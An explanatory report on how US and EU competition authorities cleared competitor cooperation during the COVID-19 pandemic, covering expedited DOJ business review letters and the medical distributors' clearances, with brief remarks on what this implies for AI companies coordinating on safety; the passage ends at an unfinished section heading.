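# COVID-19 emergency antitrust clearance and what it implies for urgent AI safety coordination

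## Why firms needed antitrust permission to cooperate in a pandemic

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, forbids rival firms to make agreements that restrict competition and forbids powerful firms to abuse their market position. In the spring of 2020, antitrust authorities in the United States, the European Union, Britain and several other countries told competitors that they could work together on masks, medicines, food and transport. Here, "clearance" means any advance assurance of this kind, whatever its legal force. Some of the 2020 clearances were letters to named firms, some were public guidance, and a few rested on statutes that protected the cooperation from antitrust claims. In 2026 some AI companies asked for leeway to coordinate on safety. How far the pandemic clearances can serve as a precedent depends on why firms wanted them and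 what each kind changed.

### The shortages of March 2020

In the first weeks of the pandemic, American hospitals ran short of masks, gloves and ventilators. Medical Xpress (2020) described state governors competing with each other and with the federal government for supplies while the national stockpile dwindled and the price of a ventilator doubled.

Only a few companies made ventilators. One of them, Medtronic, agreed to nearly double its production capacity and offered to share its technology with other companies, according to a second report from Medical Xpress (2020). The economist John Kwoka argued that stricter control of mergers in earlier years would have left the country with more ventilator makers, which complicates any case for relaxing antitrust law.

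Many of the remedies needed more than one firm. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law in the United States, gave examples in their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19* on 24 March 2020. Health care facilities might have to work together to serve communities that lacked protective equipment. Companies that had never made medical supplies might have to combine their production or distribution networks temporarily to make and deliver them.

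Lawyers saw the legal risk in such plans. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) gave the example of a town where separately owned hospitals agree that one will treat patients without COVID-19 who cannot postpone care, and the others will treat the infected. The plan makes medical sense, but the firm wrote that to "an antitrust pedant" it sounds like competitors dividing a market, one of the most serious antitrust offences. Earlier that month, Attorney General William Barr had publicly warned makers and sellers of masks and diagnostics, the companies best placed to help, that they would face criminal prosecution if they fixed prices, rigged bids or allocated markets (Alston & Bird, 2020).

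### What American law forbids

The basic prohibition is Section 1 of the U.S. *Sherman Act* of 1890, which makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" among the states or with foreign nations. A violation requires an agreement, so Medtronic could double its own capacity without antitrust permission. But an understanding with a rival about which of them would make which model could violate Section 1.

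Courts read Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw most commerce. They use two main tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements without hearing any justification for them. The standard examples are price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors had agreed on maximum fees for insured patients and argued that the ceiling kept costs down. The Supreme Court still held that the agreement was price fixing and illegal per se.

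All other agreements go through the rule of reason, under which a court weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. *Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions* (Parisi, 2025) describes a 2013 case in which a trade association of money transmitters wanted to build a shared database of agents whom its members had dismissed for breaking the law or their contracts. Competitors would be telling each other whom not to do business with, which could easily turn into a boycott. FTC staff looked at what information the members would exchange, how much, and why, and at how the association would structure and control the exchange. A third party would hold the data, no member had to take part, and each member would decide for itself whether to hire a listed agent. The staff concluded that they were unlikely to seek enforcement.

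Neither test leaves much room to argue that competition itself endangers the public, which is the argument a pandemic makes most tempting. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the rule of reason does not allow a defendant to argue that competition is bad. Parisi recounts that the FTC relied on the same case in 1995, when a body that accredits career colleges proposed to withdraw accreditation from schools with excessive tuition fees. O'Kelly and Mendel, two lawyers who bring antitrust suits, write in a note on pandemic joint ventures that courts generally do not accept public health and safety as a justification for anticompetitive conduct. A firm can still argue that cooperation brings more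 masks to market, because increased output counts under the law as a benefit to competition.

Much of what firms wanted to do in March 2020 was already lawful under these rules. The DOJ and FTC said in their statement that joint research and development, sharing technical know-how, and most joint purchasing by health care providers generally raise no concern. They excluded the sharing of company-specific data on prices, wages, outputs and costs, which is the core of what lawyers call competitively sensitive information (facts that help rivals align their conduct). But even the permitted activities are mostly judged under the rule of reason, which depends on the facts of each market. Hogan Lovells' *Reducing antitrust risk of collaborations during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) acknowledged that much of the coordination then under way was good for competition, but still advised that any collaboration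 between competitors carries some antitrust risk.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The DOJ and the FTC share federal civil enforcement, but only the DOJ can prosecute crimes. Under Section 1, a company faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. The DOJ normally brings criminal charges only for price or wage fixing, bid rigging and market allocation, so an honest joint venture runs little risk of prosecution. The prospect still worries the employees involved, because they could go to prison themselves. The threat has not faded since 2020. Axinn (2026), a law firm, counted 100 new investigations by the DOJ's Antitrust Division in 2025, aided by tips from a new programme that pays whistleblowers.

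State attorneys general can also sue under the federal statutes, for their states and on behalf of residents, without federal permission. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* (2026) describes states bringing their own challenges to large media mergers while federal enforcers settled several merger cases.

The Clayton Act of 1914 also lets private plaintiffs sue for treble damages (three times their loss), plus legal fees, if an antitrust violation harms their business or property. Suppose that five distributors reach an understanding that raises the price of 50 million masks by one dollar each, and a jury later finds it unlawful. The buyers lost $50 million and can recover $150 million. They can collect the whole sum from any one distributor, which has no right to make the other four contribute. Customers do bring such cases, and quickly. In September 2026, a suit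 alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had harmed paid subscribers by agreeing to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

A company lawyer in March 2020 had to weigh these figures against what the company stood to gain. Pooling supplies would mostly benefit patients and hospitals, while the firms would bear most of the legal risk. Even a lawyer who expected to win could reasonably advise a client to stay out of the meeting, because a defence under the rule of reason can take years and cost millions. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) similarly argues that the mere perception that enforcers might act is enough to deter a cautious AI developer from cooperation that would probably survive a legal challenge. The argument is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure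 because nobody records the meetings that companies avoid on legal advice.

### Article 101 and self-assessment in Europe

European Union law produces similar results through different rules. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) if they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Price fixing and market sharing restrict competition by object, so an authority that proves such an agreement does not have to prove its effects.

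Article 101(3) then lifts the prohibition from an agreement that meets four conditions, all of them together:

- The agreement improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- Every restriction in the agreement is indispensable to that benefit.
- The agreement does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

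If two makers of a scarce hospital drug agreed to divide the production of its different strengths between their plants, they would have to show that the division yields more of the drug than they could make separately, and that hospitals get the extra supply at prices no higher than before. They would also have to show that no less restrictive arrangement would work, and that buyers still have a real choice of supplier. Article 101 is in principle more lenient than the American per se rule, because even a restriction by object can meet these conditions, but such restrictions rarely do.

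Until 2004 firms could notify an agreement to the European Commission and ask for an exemption. Regulation 1/2003 abolished that system, largely because the Commission was receiving too many notifications of harmless agreements. Firms now judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the four conditions, which is known as self-assessment. If an authority or a court later disagrees, the firms must prove that they met all four, and the Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. This works tolerably well for ordinary business, but in March 2020 a European drug maker with a legally doubtful plan had no routine way to find out whether it was allowed before acting on it.

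### The ordinary American procedures

Since long before the pandemic, American firms have been able to ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether it presently intends to challenge a proposed course of conduct. The rules are set out in 28 C.F.R. 50.6, a federal regulation. The DOJ's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* traces the procedure to an older practice, the "railroad release", in which the Antitrust Division promised not to bring a criminal case.

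The firms submit a written request describing what they propose to do. They must disclose everything relevant, including all operative documents and any oral side agreements, and the Division may also investigate on its own. It can then state its enforcement intention, decline to answer, or take any other position it thinks appropriate. A favourable letter covers only the firms that joined the request. The Division can later change its position, although it has never brought a criminal case over conduct that firms had fully and truthfully disclosed when they asked. It publishes the request and its answer, along with the supporting information unless the firms show good cause for delay.

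The FTC's counterpart is the advisory opinion. Under *16 CFR Part 1*, the five-member Commission advises on substantial or novel questions and on matters of significant public interest, and its staff may handle the rest. Staff write most opinions, but only the Commission's own advice comes with a promise not to proceed against a firm for what it did in good-faith reliance on that advice. The promise applies provided that the firm disclosed all the facts and stops promptly if the Commission withdraws the advice.

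FTC staff also work with less evidence than the DOJ. According to the FTC's *Guidance From the Bureau of Competition* (2011), they do not routinely verify what a requester tells them and cannot compel outsiders to supply information. They therefore prefer questions they can answer without studying market power closely. Of the 134 published competition opinions Parisi counted, 119 concerned health care.

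Both agencies consider only conduct that has not yet begun. If a firm starts before asking, the FTC will not give an opinion, and its staff may open an investigation instead. Waiting for an answer therefore delays the project, usually by months. According to FTC staff guidance, an opinion typically takes several months. DOJ says in *What Is A Business Review?* that it will try to answer requests about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days if the firms submit a long list of documents at the outset, but it warns that these are "targets, not deadlines". The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), says a business review letter usually takes three to six months.

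By Morrison Foerster's count, the DOJ received fewer than five requests a year for business review letters from 2009 to 2019. It issued nine letters in 2020, after the agencies set a seven-day target for answering requests about public health and safety. The programme was then inactive from 2021 until July 2026, when, according to the firm, a DOJ official announced its return.

### Guidance, letters and exemptions

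A government that wants competitors to cooperate can offer them three kinds of relief, which differ in whom they bind.

Guidance is a general statement of how an authority interprets the law and where it plans to focus its efforts. The joint statement of March 2020 was guidance, as was a declaration issued the day before by the European Competition Network, which links the Commission with the national authorities. Arnold & Porter's *US Antitrust* (2020) summarised the declaration as saying that the network would not actively intervene against necessary and temporary measures to avoid a shortage. An authority can publish guidance within days and reach every firm at once, but the guidance does not give any firm an answer about its own plan, and the authority can withdraw it.

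In a letter on enforcement intentions, an agency tells named firms whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. On 4 April 2020, five days after receiving their request, the DOJ told McKesson and four other medical distributors that they could cooperate on supplies for treating COVID-19, Greenberg Traurig reported. Such a letter does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs, and the agency can withdraw it.

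An exemption changes the legal position, so a defendant can rely on it in court against anyone it covers. The American Antitrust Institute, a group that argues for strong enforcement, pointed in 2020 to the exemption in the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under an agreement run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, nearly 60 companies and trade groups were to share information on the production, distribution and pricing of scarce medical products, according to Competition Policy International. Pricing data is the riskiest information for competitors to exchange without statutory protection. Even in ordinary times, Australia's competition authority can authorise an agreement between competitors that brings a net public benefit, and Parisi notes that the authorisation protects the firms from legal action. The authority consults third parties first and generally has six months to decide.

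Congress has also provided partial relief. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, firms that notify the DOJ and FTC of a research or production venture face single instead of treble damages if they later lose in court. Courts must also judge them under the rule of reason. The protection comes with the filing and its publication, and doesn't require agency approval. But Felstead points out that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. That exclusion mattered little to a mask maker in 2020, because the purpose of working with a rival was to produce more.

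## How to ask the US agencies for a seven-day answer

The joint statement of 24 March 2020 applied to businesses in any sector that were responding to the emergency. A company could go ahead with a project on its own reading of the law, ask one of the agencies for an answer within seven days, or file a notification of a joint venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It could also combine these, for instance by asking an agency for an answer and filing the notification once the partners had signed.

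### Going ahead without asking

The DOJ and FTC recognised that some companies would have to act at once. For them the agencies listed five kinds of cooperation that the antitrust laws would generally allow, and cited a published authority for each:

- **Joint research and development.** The agencies called this typically good for competition, because the partners combine their resources in a way that makes them more efficient. They cited their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* of 2000.
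- **Sharing technical know-how.** The same guidelines accept that some collaborations cannot deliver their benefits without it. The agencies added an FTC article on the "safety zones" for exchanging information.
- **Practice parameters.** These are suggested standards that help doctors decide how to treat patients, such as criteria for putting someone on a ventilator. Under the agencies' 1996 policy statement on health care, they would challenge such standards only in extraordinary circumstances.
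- **Joint purchasing by health care providers.** The 1996 statement finds most of these arrangements harmless, particularly those that make buying cheaper and more efficient, and explains when they do cause concern.
- **Lobbying.** In *Eastern Railroad Conference v. Noerr Motors* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not reach competitors who merely ask the government to act. An industry could therefore meet federal officials to discuss how they should use their emergency powers.

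All of these authorities were older than the pandemic, so the list gave companies no new permission. It did show a nervous company lawyer which passages the enforcers themselves relied on. (The agencies have since withdrawn both the 2000 guidelines and the 1996 statement, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into possible new guidance on collaborations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).)

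Two of the five entries on the list apply only to health care providers, and none clearly covers two mask makers that want to divide production between their factories. For such plans, the agencies promised only to "account for exigent circumstances". They wrote that joint efforts of this kind "may be a necessary response" if they are limited in duration and necessary to help people affected by the pandemic. A lawyer could not conclude from this that any particular combination was lawful.

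Opinions differed on how much the promise changed. Arnold & Porter took it as a signal that the agencies would be more flexible. Ian Conner, who headed the FTC's Bureau of Competition, denied any change in standards. *'No Relaxation' Under COVID-19, FTC Antitrust Chief Says* (Koenig, 2020) quotes him as saying that the agencies were only speeding up their answers on "things that likely would have been cleared anyway". Both readings can be right if the agencies treat the emergency as a fact to weigh under the same standards. For example, under the rule of reason, two distributors that merge their delivery fleets for three months do less harm to competition when neither could have reached the hospitals alone.

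Some providers went ahead on their own. In *Antitrust Collaborations in Light of COVID-19*, an American Health Law Association podcast recorded on 13 April 2020, the antitrust lawyer Peggy Ward described about five hospital systems around Miami that were coordinating on beds and supplies. She cited them as an example of cooperation without a government directive, and they do not appear among the recipients of the DOJ's COVID-19 letters. Ward advised hospitals in that position to prepare an agenda for each discussion, have a lawyer brief the participants, include public health officials where possible, and avoid discussing prices or the rates insurers pay them. The law firm Nixon Peabody was more cautious, telling businesses not to enter into arrangements with competitors prematurely and to ask antitrust counsel first whether they should apply.

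A company that started work immediately also lost the chance to ask for a letter about what it was already doing.

### Writing the request

Any firm, individual or group could apply. The procedure was optional and took the place of the ordinary one, but the Department of Justice announced that it was solely for public health efforts related to the coronavirus. Applicants sent the request by email. It had to contain:

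- an explanation of how the request related to COVID-19;
- a description of the proposal and the reasons for it, including the participants, the products or services, the area and the period;
- any proposed contracts or other arrangements among the parties, with copies of the documents;
- the names of the major customers they expected to have;
- whatever information they had on the competitive significance of other suppliers of the same products or services;
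- a contact person who could answer questions.

The items about customers and other suppliers help the agency assess market power. If three firms propose to pool their output of surgical gowns, the agency needs to know whether hospitals could still buy gowns from somebody else. Arnold & Porter pointed out that, apart from the explanation of the link to COVID-19, the FTC's list matched what it already asked for in ordinary requests. Applicants to the FTC therefore got a faster answer but had to prepare almost as much paperwork.

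A complete request still left staff with questions about how the plan would work. Robert Canterman, a senior attorney in the FTC's health care division, described them in the AHLA podcast, speaking for himself and not for the Commission. Staff would want to know what the partners hoped to achieve and what incentives or commitments made success likely. They would look for real integration or shared financial risk among the partners. They would also ask why the project could not work without each restraint on competition, such as joint negotiation with insurers.

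Suppose two hospitals plan to send all their ventilator patients to one site. They can explain why they need a common transfer protocol and a daily count of free beds. If their request also included an agreement on what to charge insurers for a ventilated patient, they would struggle to justify it, and the agencies' questions would delay the answer.

Canterman also said that staff would certainly have no time to investigate for themselves during the pandemic, so the opinion would rest on the applicants' account. Requests and answers were also made public, as usual. When the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen received its letter in April 2020, the Department of Justice posted both the company's request and the department's answer on its website.

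### When the seven days began

The seven calendar days began once the agency had received "all necessary information", and the agency decided what was necessary. Arnold & Porter warned that an answer within seven days of first contact was unlikely because the agencies often ask further questions.

Suppose three firms emailed a request on Monday 6 April 2020. Staff replied on Wednesday that they needed the draft supply contracts, and the firms sent them the following Tuesday, 14 April. If nothing else was missing, the seven days ended on 21 April, fifteen days after the request. Most of the delay came from the firms, which could have attached the contracts at the start. The DOJ tried to shorten such exchanges by accepting extra information by email or, at its discretion, over the phone.

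The seven-day promise was also limited. In their statement, the DOJ and FTC said they would "aim" to respond expeditiously to all requests related to COVID-19 and to resolve those that addressed public health and safety within seven days. A group of hotels that wanted a common refund policy for cancelled conferences might have had a request related to COVID-19, but it could not have counted on an answer within seven days. Missing the target also had no legal consequence. Some merger rules let companies proceed when a waiting period runs out, but applicants here did not gain clearance if the agencies failed to answer in time.

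The DOJ nevertheless appears to have kept to its target. The Department of Justice's *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19* lists six expedited letters and reports that Antitrust Division staff finished each review within seven calendar days. The seven days run from a complete file, so they exclude the time applicants spent preparing it. In most of the six cases, federal officials were already organising the cooperation, an advantage the Division could not expect with every applicant.

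A favourable answer stated the Division's enforcement intentions for one year, so a letter dated 4 April 2020 expired in April 2021. Firms that needed longer could make a new request through the same fast procedure. Renewal was not guaranteed, although the pandemic gave the agencies good reason to agree. Expiry did not make lawful conduct unlawful, but the firms no longer had a current statement that the DOJ did not intend to challenge them.

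### Notifying a joint venture instead

The agencies also promised to process filings faster under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which can reduce treble damages to single damages. Such a filing requires much less than a request for a letter and gives a different kind of benefit.

According to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, only the limit on damages depends on a notification, and that limit takes effect when the DOJ publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. A qualifying venture doesn't need to file anything to be judged under the rule of reason or to have the chance to recover its legal fees if it wins an antitrust damages suit.

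Joint ventures for research and development or for production can file, but a production venture must have its main facilities in the United States. The companies that control its members must also be American, or come from countries that treat American firms at least as well as their own in such ventures. For example, two American firms that planned to make ventilators together mainly at a plant in Mexico could not have used a filing to limit their damages.

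The third group that can file is standards development organisations, which write voluntary technical standards by consensus. They must be open, balance the interests involved, and offer due process and a way to appeal. The Act's definition excludes the parties that take part in the organisation, so a company that helps write a standard cannot assume that the organisation's filing limits the damages the company might owe.

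A research venture sends a letter stating its name, members, nature and objectives, and encloses a draft of the public notice. Only the notice becomes public. The venture has 90 days to file after signing a written agreement, so it can start work before notifying the agencies, which the procedure for agency letters did not allow. If its members or objectives change, it must file again within 90 days to keep the protection.

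It's hard to see what faster processing added in 2020. Arnold & Porter noted that the Act already requires publication within 30 days, so earlier publication would help only a venture sued during those few weeks.

### The warnings about profiteering and wages

The joint statement ended its guidance by saying that the agencies were still ready to bring civil cases against agreements that raised prices, lowered wages, reduced output or worsened quality, and against monopolists that used their power to shut out rivals. The DOJ would also keep bringing criminal cases. In April 2020, Conner said the complaints reaching the FTC were mostly "run-of-the-mill antitrust", according to Koenig. Some concerned collusion, and others coordination that did not address the crisis or did not increase output.

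Antitrust law covers only some kinds of profiteering. A seller who buys up masks and triples the price on his own has made no agreement with a rival. In a note in the OECD's *The Role of Competition Policy in Promoting Economic Recovery* (2020), the US agencies acknowledged that hoarding and exploitation are not in themselves antitrust violations, though collusion often accompanies them. In March 2020, the attorney general set up a separate task force on hoarding and price gouging, where the Antitrust Division handled allegations of price fixing and bid rigging.

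On 13 April 2020 the agencies issued a second document, the *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19 and Competition in Labor Markets*, which did not withdraw the earlier one. According to Mayer Brown's *US Antitrust Agencies Remind Parties That Collusion in Labor Markets* (2020), it confirmed that cooperation to fight the virus would receive substantial latitude, but that collusion against workers remained a high priority. Bass, Berry & Sims reported that the agencies said they were "on alert" for employers, staffing companies and recruiters that agreed to lower wages or to cut salaries or hours. They were also concerned about no-poach agreements, in which employers promise not to hire each other's staff, and about exchanges of data on pay and benefits. According to Greenberg Traurig, they asked the public to report such conduct.

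This mattered to hospitals because many of the arrangements that the first statement encouraged involved staff. Two hospitals that lend each other nurses during a surge have to discuss how many nurses they have and when they can work, and that discussion can easily turn to what the nurses earn. In the AHLA podcast, recorded on the day the second statement appeared, Ward similarly warned that hospitals coordinating on beds should probably not discuss whether to furlough non-clinical staff or cut their pay. She accepted that hospitals sharing staff might legitimately need some wage information, and advised them to get legal advice before exchanging it.

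### The FTC's unused procedure

The FTC offered almost the same procedure as the DOJ. Mintz's *Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department Release Joint Antitrust Guidance for COVID-19* (2020) describes the same list of contents, seven-day target and renewable one-year term, but a separate email address.

The main difference was who gave the answer. The agencies expedited only FTC staff opinions, as Arnold & Porter noted, not opinions of the Commission itself. Only Commission opinions come with a promise to firms that rely on them.

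Nobody seems to have asked the FTC for a seven-day answer. In September 2020 Tara Koslov, deputy director of the Bureau of Competition, told Law360 (2020) that the FTC had received no expedited requests, at a time when the DOJ had issued four letters. Ohlhausen (2020), who had led the FTC a few years earlier, gave the same account a month later in *Antitrust in Times of Crisis*. When Parisi examined the FTC's published opinions at the end of 2024, the most recent one outside health care dated from 2013. The FTC therefore very likely never published an opinion on COVID-19 cooperation.

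The lack of interest is surprising, because health care had always supplied most of the FTC's requests. Meanwhile, the DOJ's programme had its busiest year since 2002, according to Wolters Kluwer (2020). One likely reason is that only the DOJ can prosecute, so its letter removed the risk executives feared most. Canterman suggested another when he reminded providers that they did not need an opinion and existing guidance might be enough. A hospital whose plan already fitted the 1996 policy statement gained little from a letter from FTC staff.

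### Whether the procedure ever ended

Both agencies described the procedure as temporary but set no closing date. They tied it to COVID-19 "and its aftermath", a phrase that could cover years.

The DOJ sent its last expedited letter to a group of blood plasma companies on 21 January 2021, according to the notes to *Expedited Antitrust Review of COVID-19-Related Requests* (2021). The letter's one-year term ended in January 2022. By then the whole business review programme was inactive, and it stayed inactive until July 2026.

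Yet the DOJ's web page with the joint statement was still up in September 2026. It included the full instructions for applicants, was marked as updated on 25 May 2025 and had no notice of closure. The agencies do not appear to have announced an end to the procedure anywhere else. The procedure most probably lapsed through disuse, and the DOJ left the page up.

After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the agencies set a precedent for the COVID-19 procedure by promising answers within five days. An archived copy of the Department of Justice's *Business Reviews* page from December 2020 still lists the hurricane procedure beside the one for COVID-19.

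A company that found the COVID-19 page in 2026 would be unwise to rely on the seven-day target without first calling the Antitrust Division. An AI developer could not use the procedure for a safety agreement in any case, because every request had to explain its connection to COVID-19. The developer would have to use the ordinary procedure, which has no seven-day target, unless the agencies opened a new emergency one.

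## How the Justice Department decided the requests it received

Between April 2020 and January 2021, the DOJ's Antitrust Division answered six requests under the expedited procedure, all in the applicants' favor. Makan Delrahim, the Division's head, signed every letter. In the first, to five medical distributors, he set out reasoning that the Division reused in most of the others. The distributors had an unusual advantage because the government had asked them to cooperate and federal officials were already running much of the work.

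### The medical distributors' plan

McKesson, Cardinal Health, Owens & Minor, Medline and Henry Schein distribute protective equipment and medicines in the United States. Early in the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked them and other distributors to help with shortages. The five companies wrote to Delrahim about the antitrust risk on 30 March 2020, in McKesson's *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020).

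He replied five days later, on Saturday 4 April. *DOJ OKs Medical Supply Partnership For COVID-19 Response* (Perlman, 2020) quotes him praising his staff for finishing in days a review that "ordinarily takes many months". The Division took an average of 127 days to answer a request between 2010 and 2019, according to *Competitor Collaborations During COVID-19* (Lent and Keskey, 2020).

The reply is the U.S. Department of Justice's *McKesson Corporation, Owens & Minor, Inc., Cardinal Health, Inc., Medline Industries, Inc* (2020). It describes a plan to work with FEMA, HHS and other agencies, and at their direction, on these tasks:

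- clearing bottlenecks at the companies' existing foreign suppliers;
- finding and vetting new suppliers;
- watching for places where demand was rising;
- speeding up deliveries to the areas that FEMA designated as COVID-19 hotspots;
- helping officials understand what competitive prices were, and negotiate them;
- giving officials the data they needed for all of this.

One project was already under way. Under the name Project Airbridge, the government was organising flights to bring in supplies from abroad.

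Lawyers from the Antitrust Division regularly attended meetings about the effort, so they could compare the companies' account with what they had seen themselves. Delrahim cited their "direct and continuing observations" as one basis for his decision. Their attendance is probably one reason the decision came quickly.

The distributors had already started work, which would normally have ruled out a review. Delrahim wrote in a footnote that the national emergency made it appropriate to consider the request anyway. The Division made the same exception in three of the five later letters, so in practice a company that had already started work could still get an answer.

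### Work that a federal agency directs and supervises

The U.S. Department of Justice sorted the parts of the distributors' plan by how closely the government controlled them, and began with the most tightly controlled.

Antitrust law does not apply to federal agencies. Courts have extended this immunity to private companies when an agreement with a federal agency, or a clearly defined federal policy, compels their conduct and a federal agency supervises it.

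Delrahim took this test from two appeals court decisions. In *Byers v. Intuit* (2010), taxpayers sued tax software companies over limits on a free filing service that the companies offered under an agreement with the Internal Revenue Service. In *Name.Space v. Network Solutions* (2000), the company that registered internet addresses refused to add a rival's new domains, on the instructions of the federal agency that oversaw its contract. Both courts held that the companies were immune for what the government had required them to do.

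The test can protect conduct that would otherwise be illegal per se. If McKesson and Cardinal Health agreed that one would supply gowns to New York and the other to Detroit, they would be dividing a market. If FEMA ordered the same split, the decision would be FEMA's. Delrahim accepted that the distributors' work might involve decisions on prices, wages, output, quality, bids and allocation, provided that they made those decisions only at FEMA's direction.

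He concluded that deliveries to the hotspots met both conditions because the companies would be acting under agreements with FEMA, and FEMA and its agents would be actively supervising them. He added that the Department would not challenge any conduct in response to the pandemic that met the test. This promise also covered companies other than the five applicants, but they had to judge for themselves whether an agency was really in control. According to an antitrust treatise he cited, that depends on how far the agency asserts "plenary control" over the company it has contracted with, so general encouragement from FEMA would hardly have been enough.

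### Work that officials asked for

Other parts of the plan left more decisions to the companies. For example, FEMA wanted new sources of masks, but the distributors knew the factories and could judge which were reliable.

The U.S. Department of Justice weighed the benefits of this work against possible harm, as under the rule of reason, rather than treating it as immune. Competitors who help an agency together may get products to the public faster than if they worked alone or each dealt with the agency separately. Delrahim cited a 1993 letter in which the Division had cleared a working group that was helping HHS, at its request, develop tests for smokeless tobacco. On the harm, he noted that the distributors' cooperation was narrow and temporary. He concluded that its "unique procompetitive benefits" in the emergency outweighed any hypothetical harm.

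The letter gives no market shares and does not estimate how the cooperation might affect prices, although its recipients were among the country's main medical distributors. Delrahim acknowledged in his closing paragraph that the expedited procedure was "necessarily less thorough" than an ordinary review. The Division repeated this warning in all five later letters.

### Calls and emails without officials

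The distributors told the Division that they would sometimes have to talk without an official on the call or copied on the email. Antitrust enforcers have the most reason to worry about these conversations, because competitors discussing deliveries can easily move on to prices.

The U.S. Department of Justice covered these contacts only if they were necessary to carry out FEMA's directions and if the companies kept to six safeguards:

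1. Any collaboration among the companies must be specifically intended to further government policy and efforts.
2. The companies do not use it to raise prices, reduce output or quality, or otherwise profiteer from COVID-19.
3. If officials or their consultants ask for competitively sensitive information, each company makes all reasonable efforts to share it only with the agency that asked, and not with any competitor.
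4. The collaboration lasts only as long as FEMA and other agencies need help with COVID-19 shortages.
5. When the disruption is over and the government disbands its response, the companies formally dissolve the collaboration and immediately notify the Department in writing.
6. The companies work with the Department to decide how to sequester (lock away) any competitively sensitive material that the collaboration produced.

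The companies promised to follow the safeguards at all times, including when officials were present.

Under the third safeguard, each distributor would report its prices and supplies separately to FEMA. If FEMA wanted to know the going price of surgical gowns, officials could compare the five distributors' prices and bargain accordingly, without any company learning what the others charged. FEMA could also see that one company had gowns in Ohio and another had none in Michigan, and direct a shipment without either company seeing the other's stock records. The Division wrote that this kind of two-way exchange between one company and an agency should not raise antitrust concerns. It would have been concerned if the companies had directly exchanged "sensitive forward-looking competitive information", such as next month's prices.

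Because the companies promised not to discuss such information, Delrahim evaluated their unsupervised contacts under the rule of reason. He found the benefits "unusually strong". For example, aircraft bring goods to the United States much faster than ships, so the cooperation would increase supply when hospitals were running out.

The safeguards relied heavily on trust. The companies promised to use "all reasonable efforts" to keep sensitive data from each other, which is less than a guarantee. They did not have to keep minutes of their private calls or report to the Division during the work. The Division's main protection was that its own lawyers were in many of the meetings and would probably notice if something went wrong.

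### Petitioning and implied immunity

Delrahim added that two other doctrines might protect parts of the plan, but his conclusion did not depend on either of them.

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, the protection for lobbying that the joint statement had listed, applies even if the action competitors ask for would harm competition. If the five distributors urged FEMA to send masks to nursing homes before dental practices, and FEMA agreed, a dental supplier that lost sales could not sue them for asking.

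The doctrine is less certain when the government is a customer. Some courts recognise a commercial exception, and FEMA was discussing prices and supplies with the distributors. The U.S. Department of Justice quoted two treatise writers' view that protection becomes more appropriate when the government knows about the restraint and makes a real policy choice instead of giving in to the companies' economic pressure. The case for protection is also stronger if the harm to others comes from the government's decision rather than the companies' own agreement.

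Implied immunity applies when antitrust law would conflict with another regulatory scheme. The main authority is *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), in which investors accused investment banks of colluding over new share issues. The Supreme Court held that securities regulation barred the suit, because courts applying antitrust law might punish conduct that the securities regulator permits or encourages. Delrahim thought the distributors' plan met at least several of the Court's criteria, since FEMA and HHS had legal authority over the emergency response and were using it.

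The securities regulator in his comparison supervises banks permanently and in detail, whereas FEMA coordinates disaster relief and had no comparable rules for medical distributors. A court might therefore not have found the conflict that the doctrine requires. The test from *Byers* suited the distributors better because it depends on what an agency required of them in a particular case.

### Medicines from the national stockpile

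AmerisourceBergen, another large distributor, applied ten days after the first letter. *DOJ Won't Challenge Medicine Distributor During Crisis* (Cole, 2020) reports that the company was already working with McKesson and Cardinal Health, and that the Division said it had used the same analytical framework. AmerisourceBergen accepted the same six safeguards.

The U.S. Department of Justice's reply, *AmerisourceBergen Corporation Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (2020), shows how the Antitrust Division applied the test for federally directed work to a company that was still negotiating a contract. The Division decided that, even without one, it was enough for AmerisourceBergen to act at the government's direction within a clearly defined federal programme, in this case the distribution of medicines from the Strategic National Stockpile.

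One of the medicines was hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug. The government told AmerisourceBergen how much of it the company would receive and where to send it, but not what instructions other distributors had. The drug had been donated, and the company charged neither the government for delivery nor health care providers for the medicine, so it had almost no commercial decisions to coordinate with anyone. Unlike the first five distributors, AmerisourceBergen would not be helping officials with prices.

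The company still needed to talk to competitors without officials present, and gave the example of agreeing on data fields. Distributors that report to FEMA have to use the same columns, such as product, strength and quantity, or FEMA cannot add up their figures. They could agree on the columns without showing each other their entries. FEMA was also building a tool to track medicines from manufacture to use. The Division expected only FEMA to see the detailed results, while distributors would get general findings such as which areas had shortages.

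### Hogs that no plant could take

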